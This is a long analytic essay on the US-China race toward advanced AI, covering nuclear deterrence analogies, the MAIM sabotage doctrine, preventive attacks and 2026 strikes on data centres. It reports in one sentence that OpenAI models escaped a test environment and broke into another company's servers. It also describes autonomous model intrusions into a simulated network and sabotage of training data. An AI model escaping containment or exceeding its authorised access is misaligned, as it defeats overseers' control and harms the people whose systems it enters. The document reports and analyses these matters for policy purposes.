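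Cyberattack is an exception, because the software itself is the weapon. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. These two OpenAI models had broken into the institute's hardest simulated company network, without human help, in every run they completed. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten even the institute's small, weakly defended test network until April.

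The test was easier than a real attack in some respects. The models' safeguards were off, nobody was actively defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Breaking into a company's network is also different from keeping an air-defence system disabled during a war. Still, such attempts cost so little that an attacker able to fund one could fund thousands.

Fearon suggests that if both sides have such tools, the effect might be mildly peaceful, because neither can trust its own systems enough to begin a complicated operation. If only one side could disable its rival's communications, an ordinary attack by that side could be much stronger, at least for a while. He also accepts that early users of AI on the battlefield might seize disputed territory, much as Azerbaijan's drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. A moderate lead in AI could therefore matter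 a lot in a fight over Taiwan, even if it never threatened the survival of China or the United States.

### Whether AI could defeat nuclear retaliation

Fearon mainly argues that nuclear weapons limit what any such advantage can achieve. North Korea has about 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. An AI-driven economic boom in another country wouldn't change that. To escape mutual vulnerability, the leading country would need either a strike that destroyed practically all its rival's nuclear weapons or a defence that stopped practically all of them.

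Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might make the ocean "transparent", revealing where submarines are, or pinpoint mobile launchers on land. It might also make missile defence work. According to Rendall and colleagues, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, raised similar possibilities in *Situational Awareness* (2024), an influential argument for staying well ahead of China. Hendrycks and colleagues do not work out how an attacker would do these things. They also acknowledge that the American attempt to build a missile shield in the 1980s failed despite heavy spending.

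Suppose a state attempts a disarming strike on a rival that keeps nuclear weapons in 200 separate places, and has a 99 per cent chance of destroying the weapons at each. If the chances are independent, it has only a 13 per cent chance of destroying them all. In the earlier example of preventive war, a 6 per cent risk of nuclear retaliation was enough to cancel the gain from attacking. To get the risk that low, the attacker would need a 99.97 per cent chance at every site. It could not confirm that figure beforehand, because it cannot rehearse the strike on a real opponent. The rival can also add decoys, which cost much less than missiles.

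One could object that the chances need not be independent, because an AI that disabled the rival's command system would have to succeed only once to stop all 200 weapons. Fearon answers that the effect would probably be temporary, so the attacker would still have to follow up with bombs, and that the rival can disconnect its command system from outside networks. For messages that must travel by radio, he suggests strong encryption combined with printed tables of random codes.

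Part of that answer now looks less secure. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, reported that while testing unreleased models, each company had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said the newer American standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected. Random code tables that each side uses only once would also be unaffected, because they contain no pattern to exploit. Fearon's advice therefore still works for a government that follows it thoroughly, but one that relied on older encryption would have been wrong to feel safe.

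Missile defence has similar problems. A rival could build missiles that change course unpredictably, or deliver its weapons without missiles. Fearon notes that smugglers bring huge quantities of drugs into countries that try hard to stop them, and that a desperate government might smuggle in small nuclear bombs the same way. Russia has already developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that no missile shield could stop, apparently in part because it feared American defences. If submarines became easy to find at sea, China could put some in Lake Qinghai and the United States in Lake Superior.

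These countermeasures take time, and the argument for a decisive advantage rests largely on the speed of AI progress. A leader that gained five years' worth of progress in six months might act before its rival had put any countermeasures in place. China would have the most reason to worry, because its nuclear forces are smaller than America's or Russia's. Some of the countermeasures are also alarming in themselves. If governments hid nuclear bombs in one another's ports, they would still be vulnerable to one another, but there would be many more opportunities for accidents and theft.

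Rendall and colleagues object that people may be no better at predicting what a superintelligence could do than gorillas are at predicting what humans could do to them. This is a good reason not to be certain, but Fearon had already pointed out that if AI might have any power physics allows, including control over people's minds, the only sensible policy is to stop everyone from building it. Racing to build it would be foolish, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

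Fearon has the stronger argument about a planned attack, since a leader would have to be very confident of success and has no good way to become so. His case is weaker for a crisis in which each side already expects the other to strike. In such a crisis, AI could make a first strike more tempting just by reducing the damage an attacker expects in return, because in Schelling's problem a leader who expects less damage needs less suspicion of the other side to be tempted to strike first. Fearon regards this kind of mutual fear as the likelier route to nuclear war and recommends making retaliatory forces more robust.

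### Intentions and beliefs

American restraint during the nuclear monopoly is some evidence that a leader might hold back, although a shortage of bombs also discouraged an attack. Advocates of an American lead in AI have more ambitious plans. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, on an "eternal 1991", in which the United States and its allies would permanently keep the position they held after the Soviet collapse. Aschenbrenner wanted Washington to use its lead to oversee an international safety regime. He saw this as protecting everyone, but to Beijing it would look much like a rival imposing its preferred outcome.

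In September 2026 Amodei warned that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", a passage that Bauschard quotes and criticises. Each country's strategists tend to treat their own lead as protection and the other's as a threat, as Acheson did when he assumed that Moscow knew NATO was defensive. Neither side can know who will be in charge when the technology arrives. Rendall and colleagues add that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power in the United States, so even Americans cannot be sure what their country's lead would be used for.

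The RAND political scientist Karl Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI will affect stability more than its actual capabilities. Even if a disarming strike is technically hopeless, a government could take drastic action if it thought a rival would soon be able to carry one out. European leaders in 1914 acted on the mistaken belief that attackers had the advantage. But Rendall and colleagues think many policymakers will dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it, which makes them less likely to start a war over it.

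Mueller also considers the possibility that Chinese leaders would be content to let American companies reach AGI first and then copy them, hoping to use it better. They might doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private laboratory. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. But the US government has little say over how AGI is described compared with companies that make large claims to attract investors. Foreign analysts have to decide how far to discount those claims, as the CIA did with Khrushchev's boasts about missiles.

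### What a rival can observe

No satellite photograph could settle an argument about AI in the way that photographs settled the one over the missile gap.

| | Long-range missiles | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can count | Silos, submarines, test flights | Data centres, chips, electricity use |
| What is harder to see | Future plans, accuracy | Algorithms, unreleased models, what the chips are doing |
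| Who builds it | Contractors working for a government | Companies competing for customers |
| Civilian use | Very little | Most of its use |
| How a rival can catch up | Build its own | Build its own, steal a model or download one |

Brundage thinks governments can make informed estimates of others' computing power, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres are hard to hide. But a better algorithm gets more out of the same chips, and a company may run a data centre in another country. Nobody can tell from outside whether a data centre is being used to serve customers or design weapons. Vaynman and Volpe conclude that AI lies in a "dead zone" for arms control, because inspectors thorough enough to separate military from civilian work would also learn commercial and military secrets.

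AI Frontiers is more hopeful about superintelligence in particular. It argues that a project to build it would need huge dedicated infrastructure, and that intelligence agencies would notice the power consumption and the movements of leading researchers. This would probably be true of a secret government project in the desert, but it is less convincing if the work happens inside ordinary companies. Hendrycks and colleagues observe that some of the world's most powerful corporations are already funding attempts to build superintelligence.

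In some ways, though, a Chinese analyst in December 2026 knows more about American AI than American analysts knew about Soviet missiles in 1960. The British cyber results are public, including the price of each attempt. But such knowledge quickly goes out of date. Zhou reported in September that Kimi K3 had beaten GPT-5.6 Sol on a programming test and that another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, had beaten GPT-5.6 at analysing software vulnerabilities. By December, OpenAI had two models that far outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol in the British test.

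The announcement about cryptography gives a rival less information, which may worry it more. The companies told the US government before the public, named no algorithms, and withheld their methods. They said the public faced no immediate threat. Withholding the methods was prudent because publishing them would have helped criminals. But Chinese officials now know that American companies found serious weaknesses with models that nobody outside the companies has used. They don't know which of their own communications are exposed or whether American intelligence agencies can exploit the flaws, so cautious officials would assume the agencies can.

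### Whether speed makes the race more or less dangerous

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues that uncertainty of this kind is the main danger. In the long period before AGI arrives, governments know that something important is coming but cannot judge how close a rival is or how it will react. They may misread each other as Washington and Moscow did between 1945 and 1962. Moving through this period faster might therefore be safer, provided governments can use published tests and computing use to estimate each other's progress. Kreps also hopes that AGI would help by simulating how a blockade or sanctions might play out and warning leaders of consequences they had missed.

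Brundage thinks speed itself is the danger. Companies in a close race cut corners on safety. He reports that outside testers in 2025 typically had a few days to a few weeks with a new model, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held models back for many months. Three leading laboratories had written policies that let them relax safeguards if competitors did. During the Cold War, governments had years to develop hotlines and ideas about deterrence, but AI could change the military outlook within weeks. Automated systems on both sides might also escalate a clash before any human understood it, which he calls a "flash war".

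The disagreement is partly about whether a faster approach to AGI would lower the total risk of war. If a slow approach takes 20 years and carries a 1 per cent risk of war each year, the total risk is about 18 per cent. An approach that takes four years is safer only if its annual risk stays below about 5 per cent, or roughly five times that of the slow approach. Kreps gives good reasons to want a shorter wait but no reason to think the annual risk would stay that low. The calculation also leaves out what happens after AGI arrives, which is much of what concerns Brundage.

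Kreps's argument depends on openness, but she admits that each government may gain by hiding its progress while the other reveals its own. A race strengthens that temptation. Her hope for better forecasting is also doubtful. Fearon argues that even a superintelligence could not reliably predict whether a crisis will lead to war, because too much depends on information nobody has and there are too few past cases to test forecasts against.

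Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. The cyber results of 2026 fit his timetable better than hers. If he is right, AI will advance as quickly as Kreps wanted, even if governments have not arranged for openness.

### Whether governments are racing out of fear

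In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. Like Frisch and Peierls in 1940, it could recommend a crash programme without proof that the rival had one. The United States had already restricted exports of advanced chips to China. Within months of the recommendation, according to AI Frontiers, President Biden ordered federal agencies to speed up the building of AI infrastructure, and President Trump then backed Stargate, a private data-centre venture. Stargate's investors promised between $100 billion and $500 billion, compared with the Manhattan Project's cost of about $30 billion in today's money.

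Trump's AI plan of July 2025 was titled *Winning the Race*, and his administration has cited the danger of falling behind as a reason not to regulate. Rendall and colleagues quote his declaration "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Yet the same administration has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under some conditions. A government that truly believed a small Chinese lead could end in American subjection would be unlikely to sell China chips that could help it gain that lead. After meeting Xi in November 2026, Trump also spoke of "joint guardrails".

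In 2017 China's State Council set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 is largely about getting industry, public services and government to use AI. These plans show that China wants to be a leading AI power, but they do not describe a rush to build superintelligence.

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay warning that advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It added that during an intelligence explosion, AI might develop unexpected goals and even threaten human survival. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy, considered this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Others read the essay as the journal's own opinion, not a change of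 policy.

The November essay did not call for slower development. In July, a commentary on *Qiushi*'s website had said that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer. That commentary was prompted by an incident in which OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into another company's servers. The November essay criticized unilateral export controls and "small circles" that exclude other countries, and blamed them for declining trust between the great powers. A follow-up on the site on 27 November urged countries to keep AI under human control and not to put their own security above that of others. Chinese officials therefore have to weigh their fear of AI itself against their fear of American efforts to hold China back, which gives them a reason to keep building.

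Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, at least in public. They saw neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race. Chinese companies also give away much of their best work. Zhou notes that Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.3 all have open weights, so anyone can download and run them. A government seeking a monopoly on a decisive weapon would be unlikely to allow that.

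This evidence is good but limited. Publishing a model is a sensible way for a company in second place to win customers, but it might keep a better model to itself. Public statements would not reveal a secret programme. Chinese laboratories are also interested in AI that improves itself. According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu, the maker of GLM, wants its next model to be "fully self-training". His impression is that Chinese companies have begun to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence.

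Commercial rivalry explains much of what both countries are doing. American companies would build data centres to compete with one another even if China had no AI industry, and Zhou describes the contest between open and closed models mainly as a fight over prices and profits. Rendall and colleagues cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people linked to the United States have created almost all of the story of a race to superintelligence. Technology companies do much of the lobbying, and they gain if officials believe that story. In August 2026, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called for measures to "slow geopolitical rivals".

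So far, fear of China seems to have done more to shape American policy on exports and regulation than to start the construction of data centres. But a planner in Beijing cannot easily tell whether the data centres are being built out of fear of China, and Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States is racing. In the summer of 1949 the Soviet Union did not appear bent on building a hydrogen bomb either, but Truman's announcement the following January changed that within weeks.

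## Proposals and incentives to attack a rival's AI programme

A government that feared a rival's AI programme could try to wreck it before it succeeded, instead of racing against it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superintelligence, proposed something similar in TIME in 2023. He called for an international halt to the most advanced AI development and said the countries that joined should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", as MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) recounts.

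Yudkowsky proposed airstrikes to enforce a treaty, but in March 2025 Hendrycks and colleagues argued that governments would threaten one another's AI projects even without one. They called this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War term for mutual vulnerability to nuclear attack.

### How MAIM would work

Suppose a government sees that its rival is close to building superintelligence. The rival may use the system to dominate everyone else, or it may fail to control the system, which could then endanger everyone. Either outcome would threaten the government's survival, so it will try to stop the project before it is finished. The rival foresees this, so it doesn't try to build the system.

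Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of possible actions:

1. **Espionage.** Spies read the developers' messages and break into their devices.
2. **Covert sabotage.** Bribed or blackmailed employees corrupt the training data, or hackers make chips fail more often. Training runs go wrong for many innocent reasons, so the developers may blame a bug.
3. **Open cyberattack.** Hackers shut down a data centre's cooling or a nearby power plant.
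4. **Physical attack.** Missiles hit the data centre or its power supply. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.
5. **Wider hostilities.** The government threatens things that have nothing to do with AI.

"Superintelligence Strategy" says that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) "already describes" the position of the leading AI powers, although elsewhere it says only that states are approaching that position. Its main evidence is that large AI projects are hard to protect. No country can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. Building one underground could take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still compromise it, and a rival could sabotage it during the years of building.

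The rest of the proposal is advice on keeping the standoff from turning into a war. Governments should make the steps of the escalation ladder clear to one another and improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles. They should build large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the ABM Treaty limited missile defences. Inspections would help them tell a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary commercial service. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI systems might carry out the inspections and report only whether a site was complying, which would protect commercial and military secrets.

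Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* separates "descriptive MAIM" from "normative MAIM" because one can accept the description and reject the advice. Someone who expects China to sabotage an American project might conclude that the United States should fortify its data centres, which is the opposite of what Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

### The difference from nuclear deterrence

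Under nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to retaliate if it is attacked. The Soviet Union could keep thousands of warheads for decades without provoking an American strike, as long as it didn't use them. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a state threatens to attack to stop a rival from gaining a capability in the first place, which is much closer to preventive war. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses the logic of the Cold War, when peace depended on neither side being able to carry out a successful first strike.

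*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, accepts that the structures differ and compares MAIM to the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear development. The paper calls that effort preemption, but "prevention" is more accurate.

A government that goes ahead risks less from sabotage than from nuclear retaliation. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 100 to a country and trying to build it costs 10. If rivals have an 80 per cent chance of sabotaging the project, the attempt is still worth 20 − 10 = 10 on average, so the country should make it. Sabotage would deter the country only if it were more than 90 per cent likely. Nuclear retaliation deters at much lower odds, as in the earlier example of preventive war, because it adds a further loss to that of the project.

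Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made essentially this objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A government loses its AI programme whether it gives the programme up or a rival destroys it, so it may as well try to continue.

### Objections from RAND and from Wildeford and Delaney

A threat to sabotage is useful only if the rival believes it. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Chinese leaders might therefore choose to risk American dominance rather than nuclear war.

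Suppose a rival's leaders see a 10 per cent chance that an American project will lead to domination. They rate domination as a loss of 60 and nuclear war as a loss of 100. An attack with an even chance of stopping the project would cut their expected loss from domination from 6 to 3, so it is worthwhile only if it carries less than a 3 per cent risk of nuclear war. If they become 80 per cent sure that the project will lead to domination, they should accept a risk of up to 24 per cent. On these numbers, a threat to attack becomes believable only when the evidence is strong, and by then the project may be nearly complete.

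An attack might also fail to stop the rival's programme. Mazarr repeats the argument he made with his RAND colleagues that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that a company could rebuild a destroyed data centre or move its training runs elsewhere. Better methods might also let it spread one training run across many sites, so that no single building would matter much.

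A state would also have trouble knowing when to attack. The RAND critics doubt that intelligence about a rival's progress would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war, and they see no obvious threshold for attacking. Everyone can recognise a nuclear attack, but AI improves in small steps. Wildeford and Delaney ask which step China would treat as unacceptable. A rival could keep each advance too small to provoke a response.

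A government that can't tell when a rival's AI programme becomes dangerous may strike too early or too late. Mazarr and his colleagues worried that both sides would watch each other with near paranoia, in a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also noted that a country that reached superintelligence before its rival struck might be able to block the strike. If so, a country that expects an attack has a reason to develop superintelligence faster.

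Mazarr has since questioned whether such a moment will come at all. He expects superintelligence to emerge unevenly through many small steps, with large gains in some fields and small ones in others. In that case, no single advance would give one country control over the other, and an attack would be unnecessary as well as impractical. This is a forecast, and people who expect AI to take over AI research have reasons to disagree.

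Even a government that feared falling behind might do better to steal a rival's model than to destroy the rival's project. Hendrycks and colleagues put theft on the same step of the escalation ladder as covert sabotage, but the two lead to different behaviour. A government that steals models gains from the rival's progress, so it wants the project to continue and its spies to stay in place.

### Hendrycks and Khoja's reply

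Hendrycks and Khoja think many of these objections to MAIM are really about the race to superintelligence. Poor intelligence about rivals and sudden breakthroughs would make governments nervous even if no one had proposed MAIM. Russia, for example, has a weak AI industry and might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting or copying the leading projects. Agreed steps and inspections would at least give frightened governments options short of war.

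They propose the missing threshold, which is that an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their successors without human researchers, would be grounds for sabotage. Another critic, David Abecassis, had argued that a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to react. They answer that most projections say the process would take months to years.

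They also argue that a threshold need not be precise. American generals have said that the United States might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a nationwide blackout would be unmistakable, whereas a company that moves from AI doing half its research to AI doing nearly all of it might look much the same from outside, with the same buildings and electricity use.

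Hendrycks and Khoja answer the point about costs by saying that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. If it fortified its data centres and refused inspections, others would have better evidence of its intentions. They also reject the charge by Rehman and colleagues that threatening sabotage is "unilateral and coercive". They see sabotage as self-defence against a rival seeking total dominance, which they consider the coercive act.

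Their case is most convincing for the lower steps of the ladder. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign technology companies and prepare cyberattacks in peacetime, and they don't need a theory of superintelligence to continue. It is less clear how these activities would deter a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if all other communication fails, early sabotage can itself show a rival that it has crossed a line. But the covert sabotage that Hendrycks and colleagues recommend works partly because the victim may mistake it for a software fault, in which case it receives no warning. An open attack would deliver the warning but carry a much greater risk of retaliation.

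The comparison with Iran, which Hendrycks and Khoja made in September 2025, has also become weaker. More than a year later, inspectors still cannot say where Iran's enriched uranium is. If an attack on an AI project drove the survivors into hiding in the same way, rivals would lose the visibility that MAIM depends on.

### How likely a preventive attack is

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) treated preventive attack as a political question and set aside whether the technology would work as its enthusiasts expect. They developed a framework of variables that shape the pressure for preventive war and considered three scenarios in which that pressure might lead to war. They concluded that the probability of war was low in absolute terms.

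The newsletter Import AI quotes a later version of the study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, as finding that a preventive attack is most likely if leaders think AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages. This is especially so if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage from reaching AGI first.

These beliefs matter for the same reasons as in Powell's account of the commitment problem, where war becomes attractive when a large, rapid shift in power is about to happen. How long the advantage lasts can matter just as much. Suppose a country expects to lose 5 for every year it spends behind, and values each year at nine tenths of the one before. Its total loss is 50 if the disadvantage is permanent and 5 if it lasts one year. If attacking would mean a loss of 10, the country has reason to attack when it expects a permanent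 disadvantage, but should wait when it expects to be behind for only a year.

Few leaders currently seem to hold all these beliefs. Mazarr reports that Chinese experts mostly see a gradual competition in which using AI widely matters as much as having the best model. Wildeford and Delaney note that governments regard training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous. That makes an attack less likely, but it also weakens the threat that MAIM relies on for deterrence. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as security officials grasp the danger, and they would welcome more vigilance. If the RAND finding is right, that change would also make an attack more likely.

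Import AI points out that advisers who tell government leaders how powerful AI may become could give them the beliefs that make an attack tempting. Keeping quiet is also hard to defend, because leaders who learn late will have less time to think.

Burdette and Demelash also found that a preventive war was relatively more likely to be an attempt to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one, plausibly because a country with AGI would already know what it could do and might have better weapons for an attack, while a country without it would be acting on a forecast. However, the United States did not attack to preserve its nuclear monopoly in the 1940s, even though some of its officials wanted to. MAIM mainly concerns the opposite case, in which the country that is behind attacks the leader.

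The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) divides the race between the US and China into four phases: both countries are pursuing AGI, one is close to it, one has it, and both have it. A country would be tempted to protect its monopoly in the third phase, but proposals to attack already exist for the second. In 2026 the analyst Jacob Stokes wrote that if China came close to AGI first, Washington should consider extreme measures, including strikes on the data centres that train and run the Chinese system. CNAS warns that the phases may blur if nobody can tell when AGI has arrived. A US president could then order a strike to prevent a Chinese monopoly that already existed or was still years away.

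### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Countries at war have already attacked data centres. In March 2026 Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*. Amazon said in September that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had recovered from copies or backups. Iran has also threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus originally meant to cover ten square miles.

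Russia attacked Ukrainian data centres in September, disrupting internet access for 100,000 households (TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access* (2026)). Ukraine then retaliated against much larger targets. Between 8 and 11 October, its drones hit three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's main internet company. They hit a Sberbank site on 14 October and one serving the social network VKontakte on 18 October. Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) reports that most experts expected repairs to take months, if not years.

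Ukraine's attacks on Yandex's supercomputers support the claim that data centres are easy to damage. Data centres are large and can't move, and a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting harm. Hendrycks and colleagues had worried about hypersonic missiles, but Ukraine did the damage without them. The supercomputers also ran on American Nvidia chips that Russia will struggle to replace.

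The attacks are much weaker evidence that a government would go to war over AI. The Council on Foreign Relations describes the Yandex strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukraine's own data centres. It expects them to have minimal effect on the global AI race, because Russia may be three to five years behind the United States and China. The countries involved were also already at war, so hitting one more kind of target added little danger. Most attacks on nuclear programmes before 2000 likewise took place during wars that had begun for other reasons. Russia's nuclear arsenal did not deter Ukraine, which had been resisting an invasion for four and a half years, but Chinese leaders considering a peacetime strike on Texas would have far more to lose.

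The Yandex strikes also show how hard it would be to limit an attack to a dangerous AI project. Two of the three sites handled both AI and everyday cloud services. Russians lost access to banking, maps and taxis, and courts reportedly had to postpone hearings.

### Three ways to avert an attack

Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, writes in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that a government can protect its AI programme, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rival.

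Protection includes air defences, concealment, stronger buildings and spare capacity. Yandex had rehearsed losing one of its six data centres, but it lost three in four days. Ukraine did better by storing critical data in allied countries, which Russian law forbids Russian companies to do. Much of the money has to be spent before anyone knows whether an attack will happen, and an attacker can look for whatever remains exposed. Mueller adds that low odds of success deter only if trying is expensive, so someone who can attempt a cyberattack for very little money may keep trying even if almost every attempt fails. He also counts striking the rival's means of attack first as protection, but this could start the war that the government hoped to avoid.

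Several RAND researchers now favour resilience over threats of sabotage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should prioritise avoiding disaster over winning the race, partly by making its AI industry better able to withstand attack. Mazarr recommends resilience along with better intelligence, continued investment in AI and a promise not to attack the other side's programme.

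Threatening retaliation is cheaper, because the United States and China already have the forces for it. Nobody could bombard American data centres anonymously, and the risk of a nuclear response would discourage a large attack. It would do less to discourage a small act of sabotage that the victim might never trace. The threat of retaliation in kind may also fail to deter a country that is losing the race, since it might sacrifice its own AI programme to destroy a better one. Building data centres near civilians would make the threat of heavier retaliation more believable, because an attack on them would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building them in remote places to make escalation less likely.

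Reassurance means making it more acceptable for the rival not to attack, for instance by sharing technology or allowing inspections. A government could even deliberately leave its own data centres exposed to attack. Mueller thinks this would be difficult for the United States, whose AI industry is large, contains a lot of duplication and belongs mainly to private companies. Rewards also work best if they continue only as long as the rival behaves well, because a one-off reward gives it no reason to hold back afterwards.

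A government can't fully pursue all three approaches. Some measures, such as getting better at tracing cyberattacks, cause little conflict, but protecting AI sites conflicts with deliberately leaving them vulnerable. Mazarr wants the United States to disperse, conceal and harden its AI sites so that nobody is tempted to attack them. Hendrycks and Khoja would treat a rival's refusal to stop hardening its sites as evidence of belligerence. If the United States followed Mazarr's advice and China followed Hendrycks and Khoja's, China could treat American precautions against an attack as a reason to attack.

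## How shared catastrophe and the number of competitors change the game

A government that fears a rival's AI programme usually fears what the rival would do with it. But a new technology might also ruin everyone, whoever builds it. In that case, Washington would have reason to fear an American success as well as a Chinese one. The physicists who built the atomic bomb had to consider this possibility before they had a bomb to test.

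### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller told a small group of colleagues that an atomic explosion might be hot enough to make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, so one patch of burning air might ignite the next until the whole atmosphere had burned. Arthur Compton, who ran the bomb project's Chicago laboratory, later said it would have been better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending human life.

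Teller and two colleagues set out the calculation in a 1946 Los Alamos report. Such a fire can spread only if the burning air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses it. Hot air loses energy mainly because its electrons emit radiation that escapes. The physicists compared gains with losses over a range of temperatures, choosing the more dangerous assumption wherever the physics was uncertain. Losses always exceeded gains. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started".

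The margin shrank as the temperature rose, which worried them, but only bombs far larger than those then planned could have reached such temperatures. They still asked for further work, because the argument was complicated and rested on few experiments. Physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory re-examined the question in 1979 and found that even a bomb of 20 million megatons could ignite the oceans only if seawater held about twenty times as much deuterium as it does.

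If the calculation had instead shown a 10 per cent chance of disaster, an American test would have been as dangerous to Americans as a German one, and both governments would have done better if neither tested. Compton's remark implies that he would have held back even if Germany did not. Hitler may also have sensed the problem. Albert Speer recalled that Heisenberg would not promise that a chain reaction could be controlled, and that Hitler disliked the idea of ruling a planet turned into a glowing star.

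### Nuclear winter

Nuclear weapons might also ruin everyone through smoke. If burning cities sent enough soot into the stratosphere, above the rain that would wash it out, the soot could dim the sun for years and destroy harvests around the world. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) review the estimates in *Extinction of the human species*. Xia's team estimated that a war between India and Pakistan could kill more than 2 billion people, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. Reisner's team expected less soot to reach the stratosphere and much milder effects. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think a nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction directly, though it would leave the survivors far less able to cope with anything else.

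*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a report by the US National Academies, reviewed this research without running new models. It proposed four scenarios for future work, from a single detonation to an exchange of 2,000 warheads, and noted that many older studies had assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, more than now exist. Uncertainty builds up at every step from the explosions to the fires, the smoke, the weather and the food supply. Two of the largest unknowns are how much of a modern city would burn and how high the smoke would rise. The height matters because soot falls fairly quickly from the lower atmosphere but can stay in the stratosphere for years.

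Scientists' views on nuclear winter have tended to divide by employer. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that researchers at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly doubt it. In the 1980s Teller stressed the uncertainties when arguing against the astronomer Carl Sagan, who had helped introduce the idea. Ross suspects that the weapons laboratories' interests influence their scientists' judgement. That may be so, but it isn't evidence of how high the smoke would rise. A United Nations panel is due to report in 2027.

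If the higher estimates are right, a country could destroy its enemy's cities without suffering any explosions at home, and its people could still starve. Researchers call this "self-assured destruction". Ordinary deterrence depends on someone deciding to retaliate, but this harm would occur without that decision. It also differs from an accident with AI because it would result from a deliberate attack.

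| Danger | What sets it off | What a state avoids by holding back alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | Its own attack | The retaliation |
| Nuclear winter | A large attack by anyone | The winter its own attack would cause |
| Ignited atmosphere or uncontrolled AI | Anyone's use of the technology | Only the risk that its own work would add |

Deterrence works because a state can avoid retaliation by not attacking, but a state that stops building AI is still exposed to an accident in someone else's laboratory. Much of the disagreement among formal models of an AI race stems from how they represent this difference.

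### A model in which both sides can hold back

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for RAND, describe two countries that choose at the same moment whether to develop AGI at an ordinary pace or accelerate by spending less effort on safety. Exactly one of them will get there first. Four quantities matter:

- *A* is the value of getting AGI first.
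- *B* is the value of coming second, for instance by adopting the technology later.
- *x* is the chance that a country that holds back still gets there first while its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
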